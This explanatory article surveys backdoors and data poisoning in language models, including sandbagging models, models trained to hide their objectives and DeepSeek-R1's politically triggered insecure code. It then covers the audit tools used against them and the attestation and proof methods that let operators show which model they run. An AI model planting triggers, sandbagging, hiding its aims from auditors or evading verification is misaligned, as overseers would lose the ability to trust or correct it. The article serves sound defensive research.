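Anyone who controls some of the training data or the weights can plant a backdoor. An outsider can publish poisoned documents on the web for developers to collect as training text. A contractor can slip poisoned examples into a fine-tuning dataset. A stranger can fine-tune a popular model and upload the result as a useful derivative. The original developer can do it most easily, since it controls the whole process. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, which makes it easier for a single actor to introduce a backdoor.

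Poisoning the training data takes surprisingly few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

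Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of this length. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

Gibberish is easy to notice, so this backdoor is less worrying than one that leaks patient records. But the researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. The model still refused when the trigger was absent, so an auditor who tested its refusals would have seen nothing wrong. Kimi K3 has over 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at that size.

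An operator can't count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training poisoned models on clean data, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German weakened only slowly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also describes ordinary safety training as unreliable for removing backdoors. It cites a more specialised kind of training that worked better in the models tested and didn't require knowing the trigger.

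### Why random prompts miss a rare trigger

Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary prompts. The chance that a test with n random prompts includes it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n.

If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, an auditor who tests 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of triggering the behaviour. A 95% chance would require about 3 million prompts, and the auditor would still have to notice the bad answer.

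A meaningless string is even harder to find by chance. If the trigger is three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^15 possible strings. A million random texts of 1,000 tokens each have about 10^9 places where the string could occur, so the chance that any of them contains it is about one in a million.

The auditor can still correctly report that the model fails on very few ordinary prompts. But this gives little reassurance if an attacker knows the trigger, because they could put it in every referral letter they send to the hospital.

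### Politically triggered behaviour in a released model

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, by the security company CrowdStrike, describes behaviour of this kind in DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike asked the model to write programs and added irrelevant details, such as that the customer was run by Uyghurs. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, CrowdStrike tried 50 tasks with 121 combinations of trigger words, five times each, or 30,250 tests in total.

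Lawfare reports that without the added details, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerabilities, compared with 16% for a Western open model. Mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet made the code significantly less secure. CrowdStrike reports an increase of almost 50% over the baseline, which would bring the rate to about 28%. According to heise online's *DeepSeek-R1 Generates Insecure Code with Politically Sensitive Terms*, R1 also refused to write code in 45% of cases that mentioned Falun Gong.

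These tests show that irrelevant political words affect the security of R1's code, but not why. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes CrowdStrike as saying that deliberate training to produce insecure code "seems unlikely". CrowdStrike suspects emergent misalignment, in which training the model to follow Chinese censorship rules had an unintended effect on the code it writes. That explanation is also unproven, and outsiders would probably need the training data to check it.

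R1's behaviour differs from a typical planted backdoor because the fault also appears without the trigger, only less often. CrowdStrike found the behaviour by guessing which words might matter and testing them in prompts, so an auditor who guessed wrong would have missed it. This method requires only black-box access.

### Searching for the trigger

Some software looks for triggers without anyone having to guess them first. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. Models memorise some of their training text, possibly including the poisoned examples, so the scanner has the model generate many texts without a prompt and collects recurring strings as possible triggers. It then ranks these strings by how they affect the model's output and its attention, the part of the calculation that determines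 how strongly earlier tokens influence later ones.

The scanner needs full access to the model to read its attention values, but it doesn't need the training data or any retraining. Microsoft claims a low false-positive rate (The Hacker News, 2026). *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In one test, six models had backdoors that made them write insecure code, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. It works best on fixed strings and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. Those probably include political subjects, which a prompt can raise in many different words.

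*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined the scanner's first step with a less rigid trigger. The researchers used a model whose backdoor responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. They generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. If one in 512 is the true rate, an auditor who generated another 512 texts would have about a 37% chance of getting none related to the backdoor.

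### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

The researchers got more out of the same 512 texts by comparing activations, the numbers a model calculates in each layer as it processes text. If an auditor has both the original and the modified model, they can run a text x through each and measure

d(x) = ‖h′(x) − h(x)‖,

where h(x) is the list of activations in the original model, h′(x) is the list in the modified one, and the double bars mean the length of the difference. Suppose the original gives (1.0, 0.2, −0.5) and the modified model gives (1.1, 0.2, −0.3). The length is √(0.1² + 0² + 0.2²), or about 0.22. A text with a much larger value than the others may be close to something the fine-tuning taught, which subtracting the weight files would not reveal.

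In the Harry Potter case, ranking 512 texts by differences in activations put the related one, a question about the title of the fourth book, in second place. The first and third were a string of digits and a statement about arithmetic, both essentially noise. The question wouldn't set off the backdoor because it isn't obsessive enough, so an auditor would get a useful lead but would still have to work out the trigger from it.

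*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Minder and others in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that could only send prompts.

Comparing a modified model with the original requires full access to both. The comparison can help a bank check an adapter from a contractor, but it won't help find a backdoor that the original developer planted, because both models would have it.

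### Reading internal activity

An auditor can also study the activations of a single model. A linear probe is the simplest tool for this. The auditor collects activations from two sets of texts, for example honest and deceptive answers, and uses the difference between their averages as a direction v. The score for a new text is

s(x) = v · h(x),

the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in v and h(x). A high score suggests that the new text resembles the first set.

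Probes have worked very well on models with known backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites an experiment in which probes detected that a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered case scored higher than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were built from generic pairs of texts with no information about the trigger. But a probe can react only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for continuous monitoring on the cluster than for searching for backdoors before deployment.

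Sparse autoencoders split a model's activations into many separate features, some of which people can label with a meaning. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied them to models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that had a backdoor in which a trigger switched English text to French or German. The features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so turning one off might leave the backdoor working. The researchers also knew the triggers in advance, which a real auditor would not.

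Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that turns activations into ordinary sentences. It trains two copies of the model. The first converts an activation h into a written explanation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. If the reconstruction is ĥ, training tries to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖².

An explanation that allows a good reconstruction must contain much of the information in the activation, but it doesn't have to be true. In one of Anthropic's examples, the explanation quotes a phrase about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the text. An auditor can check a claim like that against the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of verifiably false claims did not fall as training continued.

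Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in the explanations of a model's activations by rewarding true claims in a short final phase of training. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. They tested the method on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B with tasks that resemble an audit. In one, they asked Qwen to identify the native language of people who had written English essays. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when given explanations of its own activations than when given the essays. The explanations can therefore reveal information that a model has but can't report.

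The explanations were less useful for showing why a model gave a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether they could show that a misleading hint had caused the error. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can find this out more directly by removing it from the prompt and running the model again.

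The method also takes a lot of compute. It produces hundreds of tokens for every activation it explains, so reading a whole transcript is impractical. For a model as large as Kimi K3, training the two copies could take more than 300 H200 cards. Anthropic has published trained versions for several open models, which saves their operators most of this compute.

As of 3 December 2026, Anthropic based some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but did not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Its interpretability team had also moved away from trying to explain models completely, as Google DeepMind's had a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One of Lindsey's reasons is the concern that models increasingly solve problems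 without writing out their reasoning, which leaves black-box auditors with less to read.

### Automated auditing agents

Searching a model by hand is slow, so researchers have used other language models to do it. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to measure how well this works. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. They then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

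The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model. It questioned each model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens and submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table shows the average success rates for some of these sets.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
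| Transcripts of ready-made tests | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | Black-box, with control of the exact input | 58.0% |
| Many generated situations in which the model writes the user's next message | Black-box, with control of the exact input | 53.2% |
| Many generated prompts with the first words of the answer supplied | Black-box, with control of the exact input | 51.6% |
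| Adjusting activations to make answers more honest | Full | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's activations. They require control over the exact text the model receives, which an operator has on its own machines but many hosted services do not offer.

Tools that use activations sometimes helped. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it did so in 8, although two of the black-box tools each raised the count to 15. In other cases, extra tools distracted the auditor. Adjusting a model's activations to make it more honest often made it falsely confess to misbehaviour, which misled the auditor.

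Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The text-continuation tool found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned it from documents. When the model had learned it from conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

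AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. Allowing ten guesses also makes the success rates look better than they would be in practice. If only one guess is right, an operator has nine wrong ones to investigate. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might raise fewer false alarms and make fewer wrong guesses.

### Blind tests with human auditors

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three teams had access to the weights and the training data, and found the aim. The fourth could query the model but had neither the weights nor the training data, and failed. The experiment didn't include a normal model for comparison,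 so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, did include normal models. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two sandbagged (performed worse than they could) on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were benign. To confuse the auditors, the team also gave models odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives.

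A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify which of the five models were sandbagging. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes to the activations, but could not train the models. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three benign ones. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but the harmless habits also triggered them.

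The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. This exposed the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than coin tosses would on average. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the benign ones too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An operator that only wants to measure a model's full ability may not need to know whether it was.

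### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Researchers plant behaviours so that they know what an audit should find, but planted behaviours may be easier to detect. Minder and others found that fine-tuning on one narrow subject leaves a compact trace in the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse and harder to find.

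Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to detect. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided to underperform for its own reasons might reveal them in its written reasoning, or might resist attempts to restore its performance. The experiment is therefore most relevant to a malicious developer that trains a model to deceive auditors.

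DeepSeek-R1's insecure code is probably a better example of a natural fault. A range of political subjects triggered it, but only some of the time, and it may have been an accident. None of the blind tests used a behaviour quite like this, so their success rates may not apply to it.

### Are the weights enough without the training data?

The 2025 Anthropic experiment doesn't show whether access to a model's activations can make up for missing training data, because the team that failed had neither. Anthropic later used a similar model to test its method for turning activations into text. Auditors with that method but without the training data discovered the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts. With other interpretability tools, they succeeded less than 3% of the time. Activations can therefore partly make up for missing data, but an auditor who relied on them would still usually fail.

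Most operators have to audit a model without its training data, because developers rarely publish it. Even with the data, poisoned documents can be hard to find. Souly and colleagues' largest dataset had one poisoned document in every 620,000, assuming the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones. Someone who read 1,000 at random would have a 0.16% chance of seeing one. Software can search for strange recurring strings, but this won't catch the hidden signals that distilled data can carry.

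An operator has the data for its own fine-tuning. That dataset is much smaller than the base model's training data, so the operator can check where each part came from and search all of it with software. The operator can then focus the rest of the audit on the base model and any adapters from outside.

### What can an operator conclude from a clean result?

Suppose 2% of the derivatives from a certain source have a hidden behaviour. An audit detects it 58% of the time, like the best tool in AuditBench, and raises a false alarm on 10% of normal models, a figure invented for this example. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour is

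(0.02 × 0.42) / (0.02 × 0.42 + 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 0.9%.

A clean audit result roughly halves the risk of hidden behaviour. If the audit raises an alarm, there is still an 89% chance that the model is normal, so the operator should investigate before discarding the model. With a detection rate of 22%, as on the hardest models in AuditBench, a clean result would reduce the risk only from 2% to 1.7%.

Running the same audit again may not help much, because some behaviours are consistently easier to find than others. Using ordinary chat, the AuditBench auditor detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it detected a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. A second audit that uses a different method is more likely to find what the first one missed.

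An operator can also reduce the harm a backdoor could do by limiting what the model can do without human approval. If the hospital's model only drafts summaries of referral letters, and a clerk checks each summary against the letter, a trigger hidden in a letter could still produce a bad draft, but the clerk might catch it. If the same model could change prescriptions without approval, the hospital would depend on the audit having found every trigger.

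## Can an operator prove to outsiders what its cluster runs?

A hospital group can check its own cluster at any time, but a regulator can't do the same to find out whether the group still uses the approved model. A bank's customers may want similar assurance about its lending model, and a party to a treaty may want evidence that another state isn't training a forbidden model. The operator has to provide this evidence without revealing confidential data, and it may also want to keep its modified weights secret.

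According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company today can show an auditor only a log. A log is weak evidence when the operator is under suspicion, because the operator writes it. Stronger evidence may be possible, since *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable with current methods.

### Remote attestation, step by step

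Some processors have a confidential-computing mode, which encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's administrators cannot read or alter it. Remote attestation lets such a machine show a distant party what it has loaded.

The process begins with measurement. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the result to a running value:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the component).

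Changing, omitting or reordering any component gives a different final value. The serving software can then hash the weights and include that hash in the evidence, as *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes. Outsiders can rely on that hash only if they trust the software that calculated it, so it helps if the software is open source.

Next, the processor signs the measurements with a key traceable to the chip's maker. The signed report also contains a random number from the outsider, which prevents the operator from reusing an old report. The GPU has to produce its own report. For Nvidia's Hopper chips, this report shows that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, according to *EnclaveX* (2026).

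The outsider checks both signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes such a list for models, serving software and system prompts.

If everything matches, a key server can send the machine a key, for example to decrypt patient records. It withholds the key if the machine's software has been altered.

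A valid attestation report shows that a genuine chip loaded particular software and files. The report would be equally valid if the model had a backdoor. It also covers only the machine that produced it, so the operator could be sending some requests to a server without attestation.

Researchers have partly addressed both problems. In *Attestable Audit*, a program on an attested machine tests the secret weights and links their hash to the score. A customer who sees the same hash in a server's report can look up the score without seeing the weights, although the score is only as informative as the test. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) links individual answers to the model by signing hashes of the weights, inputs and output. One signature can cover a batch, which reduces overhead.

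### How fast and how secure it is

Confidential computing now reduces speed only slightly if the operator configures it well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without the protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs. With the protection on, inference was about 1–3% slower with good settings and 30–40% slower with bad ones. Training was 10–13% slower. Most of the delay came from encrypted communication, while the GPUs' arithmetic was hardly affected. Sending one instruction to a GPU took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports similar slowdowns of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost zero for one with 70 billion.

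Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured only speed and assumed the system was secure. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical attacks, disclosed in 2025, that extract secrets from protected machines using a device attached to the memory. Preventing them requires changes to the processors. An attacker needs physical access to the machine, so tightly guarded data centres are safer. Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what its H100 protection covers, according to noze.

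The guards are much less reassuring on a private cluster. Confidential computing normally protects a customer from whoever runs the machines, but here the operator is trying to convince an outsider and has physical access to the servers. A regulator that seriously distrusts an operator would want the servers in a building guarded by someone else, or at least tamper-evident seals and unannounced visits.

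### Recomputing a sample of the answers

An outsider with a trusted copy of the weights can rerun some of last month's requests and compare the answers with the operator's. The answers often don't match exactly, even when the operator is honest.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order depends on the type of GPU and on how many requests it is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change too.

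*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though the software always picked the most likely token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites another in which the outputs of reasoning models run on 12 set-ups diverged within about 100 tokens on essentially every problem. Special software can make results repeatable on one type of GPU, but not across different types, and it slows matrix multiplication by about 20%.

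Karvonen and colleagues avoid much of the problem by checking the recorded answer instead of generating a new one. Their software reads the prompt and recorded answer together and computes which token the approved model would have picked at each position, given the recorded text before it. An early difference therefore doesn't affect later comparisons.

Models usually pick tokens partly at random. In the method these researchers study, the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

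total = score + temperature × random number.

The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The random numbers come from a seed, so a checker with the same seed gets the same numbers. Suppose the checker's totals are 7.31 for "stable" and 7.29 for "improving", and the recorded answer has "improving". The gap of 0.02 is probably due to rounding, whereas a gap of 3 would suggest a different model. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on machines known to run the declared model. Somebody other than the operator should choose the seed, because otherwise the operator could try many seeds and keep the answer it prefers.

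In tests of the method, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, it distinguished a 4-bit version of a model from the original with an AUROC above 0.999, so a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch at least 90% of the 4-bit samples. The method requires no extra computation from the operator, and the checker can typically read an answer three to five times as fast as a model can generate it. It works less well if the operator and checker have different GPUs. For one Qwen model, ordinary differences between A100 and H200 cards made it hard to detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

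With another method, *TOPLOC*, the operator stores small fingerprints of the model's internal activity with each answer. Its developers report no errors in tests on different types of GPU. But Karvonen and colleagues say that its threshold fails to detect small changes such as quantisation, and that an operator could get valid fingerprints for any text by running that text through the approved model afterwards.

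### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Recomputation requires the operator to let someone else use its weights. With a cryptographic proof, the operator instead publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It later proves that the committed weights produce a given answer to a given prompt. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying tables of numbers. If the operator claims that A × B = C, a checker can choose a random column r and test whether

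A × (B × r) = C × r.

For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to recompute the full product. If the checker picks each entry of r at random from a billion possible values, a wrong C has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. Proof systems extend this idea to commitments, so the checker doesn't need the tables.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that works on the 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a system designed for auditors of open-weight models. The FlashProve figures below come mainly from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

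| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active | 32 billion parameters |
| Proving time compared with inference | About 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
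| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overheads are not directly comparable because each team used a different inference system as its baseline. The proofs also cover different things. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly, and FlashProve cannot check random sampling. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the sampling.

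Both systems require a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, because ordinary rounding would make exact proofs impossible. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg's version gave the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A hospital would have to test this version as a new derivative and serve it to its clerks before it could prove anything about the answers they receive.

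*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by checking random parts of the ordinary calculation and allowing for rounding. With the default settings, an operator could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% means the proof takes about 6.6 times as much computing. In the main demonstration, the proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

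Faster proofs check even less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes committing to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then revealing only the values along selected paths through the network. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a full calculation by a model with 7 billion parameters.

Outsiders also have to trust the proof software. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to verify FlashProve's protocol, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

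### Proofs of training

A proof of inference doesn't show how the operator made its derivative. The hospital group might want to prove that it started from the approved base model and trained only on a dataset that an ethics board had reviewed. It could commit to the base model and the dataset, and then prove that the stated training procedure turns them into the committed derivative. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents such a proof for adapters, and the proof keeps both the weights and the training data hidden.

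In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one step of adapter training on 2,048 tokens took about 17 seconds for a rank-8 adapter and 31 seconds for a rank-16 one. At those speeds, proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours at rank 8 and 87 hours at rank 16. Checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, committing to the weights took about half an hour, and the proof for each 512-token challenge took 131 seconds. Kimi K3 is far larger, and full training involves trillions of tokens. Even a complete proof could not show that the dataset was accurate or free of poisoned examples, or that the operator had trained no other models.

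### Inspectors, secure rooms and certificates

Older inspection methods need no new cryptography. An inspector on site can count servers, follow cables and look for machines that the operator never mentioned, which none of the technical methods can do. But the visit covers only one day. An administrator could also make a screen display false information, so the inspector should calculate the file hashes with their own tools.

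Outsiders can examine the weights in a secure room without being able to take them away. Huawei opened a centre in England in 2010 where vetted staff could examine the source code of its telecoms equipment. In 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff could not confirm that British networks were running the code they had examined. A secure room for weights has the same weakness, because an operator could put the approved weights in the room and run others on the cluster.

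A certifier, usually paid by the operator, looks mainly at procedures. For example, auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, typically return once a year and check a sample of records. They can find out whether changes to the model need approval, but not which weights the cluster loaded on a given day.

| Method | What the outsider can confirm | Whom the outsider still has to trust |
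|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | What a particular machine loaded | The chip makers, the reviewers of the serving software and everyone with physical access |
| Recomputation | That recorded answers fit the approved model | Whoever does the checking, and the operator to keep complete records |
| Proof of inference | That committed weights produce a recorded answer | The proof's designers and programmers, and the operator to keep complete records |
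| Proof of training | That a stated procedure produced the weights | The proof's designers and programmers, and whoever reviewed the data |
| On-site inspection | What is in the building that day | The inspector |
| Secure room | What the files in the room contain | The operator to run the same files |
| Certificate | That the operator had suitable procedures | The certifier |

### A hospital group and its regulator

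Suppose a hospital group runs a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters and handles 20,000 requests a day. An assessor has tested this release of the model, and the regulator has the hashes of its files. The regulator now wants to know whether the same release answered last month's requests.

The group has to prepare in advance. The cluster records the prompt, answer, seed and release for each request. Every night, software hashes the day's entries, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left, which the group sends to the regulator. This hash reveals nothing useful about the patients, but the group can no longer change or remove an entry without the regulator noticing. To show that an entry was in the log, the group needs to provide only 15 further hashes, or 480 bytes.

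At the end of the month, the regulator draws 300 of the 600,000 entries at random. Its staff bring a computer with the same type of GPU as the cluster and no network connection to a secure room at the hospital. They check the hashes of the weights and recompute the sample, then leave the disks behind. If each entry has 4,096 tokens, recomputing the sample takes under four minutes on one GPU, based on Solberg's timing of a similar model.

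If each answer has 300 tokens and the test wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, the regulator should expect about three flags even if the group did nothing wrong. Eight or more would occur only about 1% of the time. If a 4-bit version had answered 3% of the requests and the test caught 90% of those answers, the regulator would expect about 11 flags and would get at least eight about 86% of the time. A much rarer substitution could easily go unnoticed.

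The group could also have left requests out of the log, or recorded different answers from those the clerks received. The regulator can check for this by choosing discharge summaries from the patient records and asking for the matching log entries. With remote attestation, the serving software could sign every answer with a key that exists only inside the attested machines. The regulator could then spot any summary without a signature, as long as nobody had tampered with the hardware.

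Proofs could replace the recomputation if the group doesn't want the regulator to handle its weights. By Solberg's figures, 300 Sable proofs would take 7.7 hours on one GPU and cost about $19. Proving all 600,000 answers would cost about $38,000 and occupy 21 GPUs for a month. But Sable proofs leak some information about the weights, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights completely. At 300 proofs a month, the group would reach that number in just over five years.

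With any of these methods, the regulator still depends on the assessor's tests to know whether the model is safe.

### A treaty partner has a harder problem

A hospital's regulator can demand records and visit the site. A state checking another state's compliance has less access and more reason to expect cheating. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two options. The state could confirm that the monitored computers run only permitted models, which would support a pause on all training. It could instead confirm that training stays within agreed limits, which is probably harder but would let some training continue.

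Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help check compliance with agreements on the pace of AI development. But such proofs cover only declared computers, so the parties would also need a way to find undeclared ones. David (in Somerville) judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (December 2026) that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on methods such as inspectors and satellites.

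Satellites can find large data centres, but they are unlikely to find a small private cluster. Two servers are enough to run Kimi K3, and they fit in an ordinary office building.
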